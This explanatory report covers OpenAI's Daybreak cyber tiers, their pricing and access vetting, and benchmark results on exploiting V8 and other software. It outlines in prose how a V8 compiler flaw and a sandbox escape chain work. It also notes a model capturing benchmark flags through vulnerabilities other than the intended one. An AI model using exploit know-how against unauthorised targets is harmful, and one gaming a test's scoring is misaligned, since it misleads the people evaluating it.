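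OpenAI also did not report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber declines plainly malicious requests. The tester at the clinic software company would want the model to attack her test server on request, and OpenAI would presumably want it to refuse someone who admits that the server belongs to a stranger. The score of 95.0% shows that Red largely solves the problem of refusals for approved users, but a model that answers almost anything could get the same score as one that distinguishes well between these two people.

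### Why Blue can help with ordinary defence

OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, even though it improves the test result only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The gain is small because the test concentrates on work that Sol itself refuses. In everyday defence, Sol would often answer, but the classifiers interfere.

Many of the complaints in July were of this kind, and Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem when they tried commercial models on their logs. A classifier can mistake a record of an attack for an attack. If the outer screening would block such a request, Blue lets it reach Sol, which may answer it.

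Suppose a security team sends 1,000 routine requests and Sol would answer 980 of them, but the classifiers wrongly block 100 of those. The team gets 880 answers. Blue could raise the number to 980, and the retrained model in Red could add at most another 20. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish a completion rate for everyday defensive work. That rate would be a much better measure of Blue's value to most of its customers than the one OpenAI published.

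OpenAI's May example of the React exploit offers some support for this, because loosening the classifiers was enough to get working attack code from GPT-5.5. But Sol's limits may be different.

For the clinic software company, Blue should be enough for most of the work after a break-in. The tester could give Sol the server's logs and ask how the intruder got in, have it analyze a suspicious program that someone uploaded through the staff photo page, and check that the patch stops patients from opening each other's records. She would probably need Red for a program that combines the two flaws to take over the server.

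Blue therefore fixes some cases where Sol's safeguards interrupt everyday security work that OpenAI meant to allow. It helps only people who have applied, so a developer who triggers a false alarm once a month may never apply.

### What carried over from May

The new tiers kept much of the May arrangement. OpenAI still steered most defenders towards a general-purpose model and required separate approval for the specialized one. Customers could still test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. OpenAI began calling the program Daybreak Access, but it was the same vetting scheme as Trusted Access for Cyber. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, kept using the older name.

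The August announcement doesn't list what Blue, the lower tier, blocks. In May, OpenAI had listed activities that its safeguards would still block for approved users: stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, keeping access to a compromised machine, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. The help page's warning about offensive requests suggests that some of these blocks remained, and such misuse was still against the rules whether or not a classifier caught it.

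According to the August help page, Red required its own approval and activation, even for customers who were members of Trusted Access for Cyber or had permission to use GPT-5.5-Cyber. Those who had passed the stricter checks for GPT-5.5-Cyber could keep using it as a "legacy" model but had to apply again for its successor. OpenAI did not explain why on the page; one plausible reason is that it had approved those customers for a model that refused far more. Organizations that obtained Red could also switch on Blue.

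OpenAI also kept its ban on reselling access or building it into products for outside customers, but gave its partners more freedom. In June, partners could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sold. Axios reported that companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could now build the Daybreak models into security products, managed services and client work. By November, OpenAI had changed what each tier unlocked and was reducing refusals on some of its newest general models only for Red customers.

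### Names, limits and prices

Approved customers can use both tiers in Codex or through the Responses API, an interface that lets developers call OpenAI's models from their own programs. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* and OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, its reference pages for developers, give these technical terms. The prices are those that applied at launch:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
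| Model name | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-cyber |
| Alias | gpt-daybreak-blue-latest | gpt-daybreak-red-latest |
| Context window | 1,050,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
| Longest input | 922,000 tokens | 272,000 tokens |
| Longest output | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Price per million input tokens | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| Price per million output tokens | $30.00 | $75.00 |

An alias is a name that points to whichever model OpenAI currently offers in a tier. OpenAI planned to move the aliases to newer models as it released them through Daybreak, and to change the prices to match. A company that uses the alias gets the new model without editing its software, but its tests may then behave differently or cost more. It can avoid these changes by using the model's own name.

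For Blue, that name is the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a Blue request is identified by the approved project it comes from. An administrator at the customer's organization has to switch on Daybreak for the project, then switch on the particular model, and then create a new access key or refresh the old one. The switch for Red appears only if OpenAI has approved the organization for Red. Because access is set for each project, a company can give its security team Blue while its other projects keep the standard safeguards.

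The context window is the total amount of text a model can handle at once, including its own output. Blue accepts more than three times as much input as Red. A codebase of 800,000 tokens would fit into one request to Sol, but it would have to be split into at least three parts for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which might then miss connections between files in different parts. The limit matters less for an agent, which can search files and open them as needed. Both tiers support file search, web search, a command line and control of a computer, so either model can act on systems as well as answer questions. Customers can't fine-tune either model (train it further on their own examples).

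OpenAI set the same rate limits for both tiers. Customers on the lowest paid level can send 500 requests a minute, and those on the highest can send 15,000. The limits rise as a customer sends more requests and spends more, but they don't depend on how permissive the model is. On paper, a large Red customer can therefore run GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same scale as it can run Sol.

According to OpenAI's launch-week model page, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, the specialized model cost two and a half times as much as Sol. That was still well below Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview. The tester would pay $1.60 with Blue and $4.00 with Red to submit 200,000 tokens of code and receive 20,000 in return. The real difference would probably be larger, since GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to write more while reasoning.

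The gap widened on August 21, when OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 for input and $20 for output, according to a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The same job then cost $1.20 with Blue, while the price of GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed the same. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber costs more and has a smaller context window, even a team approved for Red has good reason to use Blue whenever Sol can do the work.

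### Availability on Amazon Bedrock

Both tiers also became available on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from different companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), is dated August 11. Amazon gives the same date, but AWS's *Daybreak Red* page lists August 12 as the launch date for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Amazon also reports that AWS's own security teams were already using both models.

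Bedrock customers pay $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6-Cyber, 10% more than OpenAI charges directly. The tester's $4.00 job would cost $4.40. AWS offers the model only from its data centers in Ohio. The Marketplace listing also shows OpenAI's lower price for requests that AWS can send to any region, but GPT-5.6-Cyber does not support such routing, according to AWS's model page.

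The extra 10% may be a small cost for a company that already runs its software on AWS. The company can use its existing access controls, monitoring and billing, and may avoid a separate review of a new supplier. It still needs OpenAI's approval before it can ask AWS for access.

The Bedrock release departed from OpenAI's earlier caution about other companies' platforms. In April, OpenAI had warned that it might limit its permissive models on those platforms because it would see less of how they were used. It had not made GPT-5.5-Cyber generally available through cloud providers. In August, it offered a more permissive model on Amazon Bedrock a day after the model's release, and the announcement did not explain how much of Bedrock customers' activity OpenAI could see.

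## What GPT-5.6-Cyber can do: benchmarks and vulnerabilities found

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to create GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was meant to be better at finding zero-days, judging their severity and developing exploit chains. OpenAI did not describe the training data or method. It says it used the finished model to find a Chrome flaw that it reported to Google on July 6, so the training must have ended at least five weeks before the release.

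To measure the model's skill, as opposed to its willingness, OpenAI compared it with Sol on four tests. It won two and lost two:

| Test | What the agent gets | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | A known vulnerability and an input that triggers it | An exploit that runs unauthorized code | GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Internal zero-day test | The current release of an open-source project | Severe new flaws, with accurate severity ratings and a good write-up | GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol |
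| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | A codebase with a known flaw, and open-ended instructions | Severe flaws, a working demonstration and a good report | Sol came first, GPT-5.6-Cyber second and GPT-5.5-Cyber third |
| ExploitBench | A known vulnerability in Chrome's V8 engine | Progress towards a full exploit, with V8's defences on | Sol led with 300 turns, and its lead shrank with 600 |

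OpenAI ranked the models in its text but didn't state their scores, so it's unclear how far apart they are. If GPT-5.6-Cyber is only slightly better than Sol, it might not be worth the higher running cost.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most are memory flaws, which let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a program's memory that should be out of reach. The missing check in the clinic software is a different kind of flaw, so a score on ExploitGym is weak evidence of how well a model would exploit it.

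The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The researchers normally withhold the patch. The agent has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that retrieves a flag, which it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A separate AI judge checks whether the exploit used the flaw in the task or a different one.

GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, had to do a lot of work to turn a trigger into an exploit. It started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed a debugging version of V8 but were harmless in the normal version. It found a variation that made the normal version read past the end of an object. It then used the leaked data to locate other objects, built a way to read any memory address, and redirected V8 to run the program that displayed the flag.

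The attack failed when the researchers turned V8's usual defences back on. Most of the successes in their May tests were similarly fragile:

| Model | Tasks solved with standard defences off | Of those, still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

GPT-5.6-Cyber's win on ExploitGym is therefore stronger evidence that it can work out an exploit than that the exploit would succeed on an up-to-date computer.

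The scoring rules also make a large difference. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the researchers' tests, but the judge accepted only 120 because the model had used a different vulnerability in the other 90 cases. In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95%, or 233 of the 898 tasks. That is much closer to 210 than to 120, so OpenAI may have counted every captured flag, though a longer time limit could also explain the difference. A defender can't learn whether a particular flaw is dangerous from an exploit for a different one, though that exploit may still be useful because it reveals a second problem.

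After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitGym that runs in isolated environments under strict monitoring. OpenAI used it for the August results, so GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score of 39.5% is not a reliable baseline for the August results.

Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage could come from refusing less. Even with the outside filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks, and each refusal counted as a failure, so a model could score higher by attempting such tasks without being any better at exploitation. But greater skill probably explains at least part of the advantage. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber directly on exploit development, and Sol's lead on ExploitBench shows that refusals don't keep Sol from doing well on exploitation tasks in a laboratory setting.

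Wang and colleagues also tested how OpenAI's ordinary safeguards affect such work. The default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it explored its environment but made no progress towards an exploit. The benchmark scores show what approved customers can get from these models, and a member of the public would get far less.

### Finding new flaws and reporting them

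ExploitGym starts with a known flaw. Much of a security researcher's work comes before a flaw is found, and OpenAI tested that earlier work with two evaluations of its own.

For the zero-day test, OpenAI gives the model the current release of an open-source project and asks for exploits with the greatest possible impact, with a technical write-up. The score depends on how severe the findings are, how accurately the model rates them and how good the write-up is. GPT-5.6-Cyber, used through Daybreak Red, did better than Sol, used through Daybreak Blue.

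Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, so a model that correctly picks out the dangerous flaws saves them much more time than one that rates every flaw as critical. Trail of Bits had found in June that OpenAI's models tended to rate everything as critical.

The Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing test gives the model open-ended instructions and a codebase with a known vulnerability, but the model can also earn points for finding new ones. It has to find a severe flaw that the developers can act on, demonstrate it with working code and write a good report. Both GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

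That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the zero-day test also included a grade for the write-up, and GPT-5.6-Cyber won it. The instructions may also matter, since models in the zero-day test were told to aim for maximum impact, which suits a model with extra exploit training, while in the other test the model had to decide what to look for. Separate scores for finding flaws and describing them would settle the question, but OpenAI did not publish them.

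If the tester at the clinic software company finds a way to take over the server, the programmers need to know which file is at fault, how to reproduce the attack and what a fix must prevent. If the report is terse, she would have to write most of that herself or ask a model to expand it. Sol would cost less for this than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

None of OpenAI's four August tests measured whether GPT-5.6-Cyber can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. The Hacker News (2026) cited research by the software company 1Password on patches written by AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, 26.0% of the patches fully removed the vulnerability without materially changing how the program behaved. Another 20.1% removed it but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. GPT-5.6-Cyber may do better than these older, general-purpose models.

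### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) sets a harder exploitation task than ExploitGym. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8 and leaves V8's normal defences on. The agent gets both a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, which shows where the mistake was, but no input that triggers the flaw. The agent has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call.

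ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, dividing the route to a full exploit into 16 steps that software can check automatically. The main stages, and the number of vulnerabilities on which two models reached each stage in May, were:

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control over memory inside V8's heap sandbox | 13 | 35 |
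| Gain access to memory outside the heap sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 18 |

The heap sandbox confines memory corruption to the region where V8 keeps a web page's data. GPT-5.5 almost always got no further than the sandbox, although it completed one exploit when Lee and Brumley ran the model through Codex instead of their own software.

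Sol was much stronger. It scored 73.5% in OpenAI's comparison table for the GPT-5.6 release, while Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. These percentages probably include credit for partial progress, because 74.2% of the 41 vulnerabilities would be about 30 complete exploits, far more than Mythos Preview's 18 in the May tests.

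In the August comparison, Sol through Daybreak Blue performed best with the standard 300 turns and used its tokens more efficiently. The gap to GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, possibly because GPT-5.6-Cyber explores more possibilities and needs longer to finish, or because Sol had already solved most of what it could. OpenAI did not report GPT-5.6-Cyber overtaking Sol.

Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which involves turning a browser flaw into an exploit. Because that task is both narrow and offensive, the result does not fit The Next Web's conclusion that the specialized model is better at "the narrow offensive task" and not uniformly better at the surrounding work. GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage on the zero-day test also included rating flaws accurately, which is useful mainly to defenders.

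Sol completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests through Daybreak Blue, yet it was the better of the two models at building V8 exploits through the same tier. The most likely explanation is that Sol's willingness to help depends on the setting. A benchmark uses an isolated copy of a program and a flaw that the developers have already fixed, while many of the requests Sol refuses could be aimed at a real victim. A Blue customer who works on a local copy may therefore get much more help with exploits than the 2.0% suggests, and OpenAI's case for treating Blue as the lower-risk tier depends partly on how well Sol can tell a local copy from a real target.

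### The Chrome vulnerabilities

OpenAI's best-documented real findings are the two V8 flaws that an attacker could have chained together. One, now called CVE-2026-15903, is in V8's optimizing compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into fast machine code.

The compiler makes scripts run faster by leaving out checks that it infers are unnecessary. For example, if a script has a list of ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and the compiler infers that the script will only access items in that range, it can leave out the bounds check, which normally stops the script from reaching past the end of the list.

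The flaw made such reasoning unsafe because the compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when V8 converted a value to a whole number. JavaScript uses the value "undefined" for something that has no value yet, and without the check, this turned into an unexpectedly large number. If the script then used that number to pick an item from the list, the machine code went far past the end of the list without detecting the error. An attacker could then read or overwrite other objects stored there in memory.

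An attacker who did this would still be inside the heap sandbox. The other flaw provided a way out through the stack used by JSPI, according to OpenAI's diagram of the attack. JSPI is a feature that lets WebAssembly programs in a web page pause while waiting for something. Together, the two flaws would let an attacker run native code, which the processor executes directly.

OpenAI claimed only that the flaws allowed an escape from V8's own sandbox. Chrome has a second sandbox around the whole process in which V8 runs, and OpenAI's diagram shows that one as a later stage. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) therefore overstated the result by saying the flaws could be chained to escape the browser's sandbox. An attacker would normally have needed at least one more vulnerability to take over a visitor's computer.

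Even so, the compiler flaw was serious. Its entry in the public catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), includes a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needed no account on the victim's machine and only had to get someone to open a specially made web page. As of July 23, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known exploitation.

Google fixed the flaw quickly. According to the Chrome release notes of July 16, reproduced by the security company Mondoo (2026), OpenAI reported it on July 6. The notes credit "OpenAI Codex Security" and do not mention GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet announced. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, but the only evidence of which model found the flaw comes from OpenAI.

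The same update fixed six other vulnerabilities. Google found all six and rated three of them critical, one level above the OpenAI finding. Arghire reports in *Chrome 150 Update Patches Severe Memory Safety Bugs* that Google had patched more than 1,400 Chrome vulnerabilities since April and had discovered most of them itself, probably with AI. So a single new V8 flaw was not unusual by July. The chain is more impressive because it required two compatible flaws and a way to combine them.

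The flaw's location in the compiler is also notable. In May, Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models could rarely even make V8 crash with flaws of this kind, because the compiler produces incorrect machine code that may cause no visible error. GPT-5.6-Cyber had to find the flaw without a patch, which those models had. OpenAI did not say how much its researchers helped.

It is less clear whether the JSPI flaw has been fixed. OpenAI says it reported both findings to Google, but its announcement gives a CVE number and confirms a fix only for the compiler flaw. In August, Google (2026) credited the same OpenAI reporter for another V8 flaw, CVE-2026-19162, which allowed out-of-bounds writes. OpenAI reported it on July 19, almost two weeks after the compiler flaw. Google's entry doesn't connect it to the chain, and the description is too general to identify it as the JSPI flaw.

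### Findings in unnamed products

OpenAI also listed much larger numbers of vulnerabilities in products that it did not name:

- At least five were in a popular mobile operating system. They included a chain that let an untrusted app gain greater rights on the phone.
- Three critical ones were in a popular database, including a way to run code on it remotely.
- More than 400 were in the kernel of a popular operating system, and each could help an attacker gain greater rights on a machine.

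OpenAI said it was working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the three vulnerabilities. Withholding product names is normal in coordinated disclosure. No public advisory appears to have linked any of the three to a named product since then.

Until that happens, outsiders cannot check the numbers. The kernel figure is the hardest to interpret. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 working exploits for the Linux kernel. The August figure is a count of vulnerabilities that "can lead to privilege escalation", which is a weaker standard, and OpenAI did not say whether they were in the Linux kernel. It also did not say how many its researchers had confirmed with an exploit or how many the developers had accepted.

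If most of the 400 are real, the kernel's developers also have a backlog like the one Patch the Planet was already facing.

### What early users reported

OpenAI gave a group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Hacker News names ten companies with access to the model, including Akamai, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Sophos. The only detailed comment in OpenAI's announcement comes from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company that specializes in imitating attackers.

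Atkinson said the model reasoned more accurately about what makes an exploit possible in practice and kept better track of complicated work. In less than a day, it had finished tasks that earlier models "had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort". He also said fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum.

OpenAI trained for these improvements, but the comment is weak evidence of them. OpenAI chose it, SpecterOps is a partner in the Daybreak program, and Atkinson did not describe the tasks. Someone who returns to a problem after weeks also knows more about it than when they started. Still, the comment concerns work on problems that have occupied a team for weeks, which benchmarks limited to two hours or 300 turns cannot measure.

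### The High rating and the missing system card

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the same rating as Sol, after finding that the model had improved on some of the specialized tasks it was trained for, but not by enough to reach Critical. OpenAI had used the High rating since GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and in May gave it to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday use (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). Some articles wrongly called GPT-5.6-Cyber OpenAI's first High-rated model.

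A rating of at least High is justified, because OpenAI lists vulnerabilities in a browser engine, a phone system, a database and a kernel.

The same list makes the upper limit of the model's abilities harder to judge. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical partly because Sol never completed an exploit chain in browser tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber then found both flaws needed for such a chain in V8, one of the most heavily defended programs in wide use.

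This might still fall short of the Critical definition, which requires a model to succeed without the kind of help OpenAI's researchers gave in this work. The V8 chain stopped at Chrome's outer sandbox, and finding 400 kernel flaws does not show that the model can write exploits for all of them. Tests of the underlying model also revealed weaknesses that would matter in a real attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol struggled with well-defended targets, staying hidden and making quick decisions. Sol also did worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long time.

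An outsider would mainly need to know how much of that the additional training changed. OpenAI had published results for Sol from its own long browser tests and from two outside groups. In the August announcement, OpenAI gives no comparable results for GPT-5.6-Cyber and does not say whether any outside group tested the model before its release.

OpenAI promised to publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber with further evaluations "at a later date", but does not appear to have done so by early December. The card could have included the benchmark scores, the results of the tests for the Critical level, and a measure of how often the model refuses openly malicious requests or exceeds its instructions. The model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5 with its own system card, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to.

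## Who qualifies for each tier and how applicants are vetted

GPT-5.6-Cyber answers almost every advanced request that Sol refuses, so OpenAI has to do much of its filtering before a Red customer sends the first prompt. Its checks depend on who is applying. Suppose three applicants want access: a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in medical software, the company that makes the clinics' appointment software, and a security vendor that wants to sell clinics a scanning service built on OpenAI's models. By late November 2026, their options looked like this:

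| | Freelance researcher | Software company | Security vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers open to the applicant | Blue | Blue, and Red with separate approval | Blue or Red, depending on the work |
| Main checks | Age, paid plan, account security, identity | Intake form, business check, OpenAI's own review | Interest form, talks with OpenAI, joint work on safeguards |
| Permitted use | The researcher's own authorized work | Internal security work by approved employees | Products and services for customers |

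Anyone can run a standard defensive scan of their own code with Codex Security without applying, according to *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, an August practitioner's guide by jakubfras.

### The freelance researcher

Researchers must be at least 18, have an eligible paid ChatGPT plan, and be in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak, though OpenAI's help pages don't list those regions. The late November version of OpenAI's eligibility page mentions the age limit and a hardware key, neither of which appeared in the June version.

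An applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, the login setting that OpenAI introduced in June for its most permissive models, before she can start the identity check. Users say a company called Persona runs this check, which involves an identity document and a camera. Next she chooses the hardware key she will use for Daybreak, and OpenAI tells her whether she has access. OpenAI warns that completing every step does not guarantee approval.

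A hardware security key is a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. When a user logs in, the website sends the key a new challenge, and the key signs it to prove it holds the secret. The signature works only for that website's address, so a fake login page can't collect one and use it on the real site, and a thief would have to steal the device.

Passkeys on a phone or in a password manager use the same method, but some of them copy the secret to a cloud account, which a thief can attack instead. OpenAI therefore doesn't accept them as the required key, but the researcher can keep one as a second way to log in. Her key must have a current certificate for FIDO2, the technical standard for such devices, keep its secret on the device, and send OpenAI signed information identifying its model. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI names the TrustKey T110 and T120 as models it doesn't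 accept.

The setting also disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. It shortens login sessions, and OpenAI does not train its models on conversations while the setting is on. If the researcher loses her keys, she can use a saved recovery code, but must then wait 48 hours. If she loses the codes as well, she may never get back into her account, because OpenAI's support staff can't switch the setting off.

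OpenAI introduced the rule because accounts can be stolen, according to an email from the company that a user partly reproduced on bubbles.town. Someone who stole an approved account would bypass the identity check, so the inconvenience seems justified. But a key can't stop the approved person from misusing the model or from lending someone both the account and the key.

OpenAI changed the deadline for getting a key. Chong (2026), writing for the key maker Yubico, announced the requirement on July 9 in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. In its August 10 announcement, OpenAI said the rule would apply to all individual Daybreak accounts from September 1, and its troubleshooting page still listed that date about ten days later. By late November, the page listed October 1 as the deadline for existing users, with no explanation for the change.

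Availability may have been one reason. On September 9, eight days after the original deadline, *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that Yubico had extended its customized OpenAI bundle to Australia, Japan, Mexico and seven other countries. But people there did not have to wait for the bundle, because they could use any other key that met the standard.

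The rule creates a problem for people who use a work account, because Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts that an employer manages through an enterprise plan or for email addresses on a domain that the employer has claimed. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user reported having had Trusted Access since April through a work address. The user said that OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal address because of the new rule, and that the new account then failed verification.

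At launch on August 10, OpenAI offered both tiers to "approved individuals and organizations", but by late November it accepted Red applications only from organizations. It acknowledged that some individuals might have Red "as an exception", but it offered no way to apply for an exception and did not say who had received one. An individual researcher who needs Red for work that Sol itself refuses would therefore have to join an organization that has it.

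### The software company

The company that makes the appointment software would follow a different process, which OpenAI describes in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Someone at the company fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails that person to begin a Know Your Business check, the corporate equivalent of an identity check. Banks use similar checks to confirm that a company legally exists and to find out who owns and controls it. OpenAI does not specify which records Persona examines.

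After that, OpenAI runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the company which tier it can use. For Red, the company must also make employees use single sign-on, a central company login that lets it cut off a departing employee in one place. GPT-6 Cyber, which followed GPT-5.6-Cyber in November, requires another approval.

OpenAI changed the application form in the autumn. By about November 30, companies could apply from inside OpenAI's products, and one approval covered both ChatGPT and the API. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to submit it, which makes it harder for an employee to get access in the company's name without its knowledge.

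A business check can confirm that a company exists, but OpenAI learns little from it about the tester who will use the model. OpenAI largely leaves the choice of users to the company, whose administrators turn on Daybreak for particular people or projects. A freelance researcher verifies her own identity with OpenAI, while an employee may get access to a more permissive model because her employer passed the checks and chose her. This is reasonable if the employer knows its staff well, but it also gives criminals a reason to get hired by an approved company or break into one.

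For a first test, OpenAI suggests that the company ask the model for a harmless local demonstration of the React vulnerability that OpenAI used as an example in May. If the model refuses, the company should first check its settings.

Governments have their own application form, and OpenAI sometimes approaches them directly. On September 23, OpenAI said it would work with Ukraine's digital ministry to offer Daybreak to the Ukrainian government for civilian defence. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems.

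### The security vendor

The vendor could pass all the checks for companies and still not be allowed to launch its scanning service, because ordinary customers may not resell access or build it into products.

OpenAI's onboarding guide also excludes "externally offered security services". An approved user may test someone else's system with permission, but a consulting firm that sells penetration tests is offering an external service, so it seems to need OpenAI's partner program even if only its own staff use the model.

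That program, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, has covered both Blue and Red since August 10. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the company named 16 members:

- Security and services companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, IBM, KPMG, NCC Group, PwC and SpecterOps.
- Technology companies: Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos.

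Partners keep control of the model and don't give their customers access to it. They can build a limited feature into a product, or have their own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the proposed fix. Palo Alto Networks uses Daybreak to test possible attack routes for clients of Unit 42, its research and consulting group.

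To join, the vendor fills in an interest form. If OpenAI thinks the proposed service is a good fit, it starts discussions, and its engineers then help the vendor build and test the service and its safeguards. OpenAI warns in *Daybreak Defense Network*, a page current in early December, that applying guarantees neither membership nor access to a model. The page, which was titled *Daybreak Cyber partner program* in August, now also features companies such as Check Point, Darktrace, Elastic, SentinelOne, Tenable and Zscaler.

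The program extends the benefits of Daybreak to customers whom OpenAI has not vetted. If a vendor sells its service to 300 clinics, OpenAI has vetted only the vendor, which must make sure that each clinic owns the systems it wants scanned. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity verification, an agreed scope, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, but it does not say which of these a partner must always use.

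### How OpenAI decides

For ordinary access, OpenAI lists four factors that affect what it approves:

- identity and "trust verification"
- "risk considerations"
- the intended use
- the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem

These factors were the same in June and in late November. OpenAI does not disclose how it weighs them, what evidence satisfies each one or what share of applicants it rejects. Rejected individuals don't learn the reason, because support staff can't give details about the checks behind a result.

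In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said its methods should avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access for legitimate use. It also said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An identity check fits these principles fairly well, because a document is either genuine or forged. The fourth factor does not fit them, because someone at OpenAI has to judge, or design a system to judge, whether the freelance researcher contributes enough to other people's security.

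OpenAI has good reason to keep secret exactly how it detects forged documents, since those details would help a thief get past the check. But this doesn't explain why it can't say what kind of work counts as strengthening the ecosystem. A researcher who knew that OpenAI valued, for instance, a record of responsibly reported flaws could provide one, and a thief would find that harder to fake than a general description of defensive work.

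### The August verification error

On August 19, nine days after the expansion, users began reporting on OpenAI's forum that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing verification on August 11 and using Blue without trouble until that day. Others said the setup page treated them as if they had never applied.

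OpenAI replied with a notice in the thread, saying that a technical issue had caused "a limited set of users" to lose access and asking them to verify their identity again. It described the events slightly differently on its troubleshooting page, where it said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and then removed access from the affected individual accounts. OpenAI apologized and called this its own error.

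The troubleshooting page suggests the fault may have been in the original approvals. If so, OpenAI gave some people Blue without checking them properly, then removed them once it found out. That would be a more serious failure than accidentally deleting valid approvals, because identity checks are one of the main protections that replace the classifiers for Blue customers. OpenAI did not say which had happened, how many accounts it had removed or whether anyone had misused them.

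Some users say they could not regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who reported having had access for more than a month said they reapplied on the advice of support staff. The new check found the account ineligible, and the staff said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. Another user reported being rejected three times and then being unable to start again.

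A third user recorded the messages between their browser and OpenAI's system during an attempt in late August. The user said the system listed them and their plan as eligible before and after the identity check, but recorded the check as failed. They accepted that this did not prove a mistake, and asked OpenAI only to compare its record with Persona's. Support staff repeatedly replied that they could not override the decision.

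These accounts are unverified and come from people who had problems, while those who got their access back had little reason to post. Some of the rejections may have been correct. But the complaints agree on one point with OpenAI's troubleshooting page, which stated around August 20 that Daybreak verification did not support "retries or appeals". OpenAI made an exception for people affected by its error, who could reapply under the current requirements with no promise of success.

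By late November, OpenAI had relaxed the rule a little by letting applicants who fail try again if the system offers another attempt. Support staff still can't overrule or explain the result. An appeal to a human reviewer would take OpenAI time and give some impostors another chance, but without one OpenAI can't reliably learn how many genuine defenders it turns away. The case for an appeal is strongest for people who were already using Blue and lost access through OpenAI's mistake.

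### Whether vetting favours large firms

Companies have an easier route than individuals. They can apply for Red, and OpenAI tells them to contact their account team if they have setup problems. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already raised a broader problem in June, arguing that security companies, which had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, now also needed AI developers to give them access to the best models.

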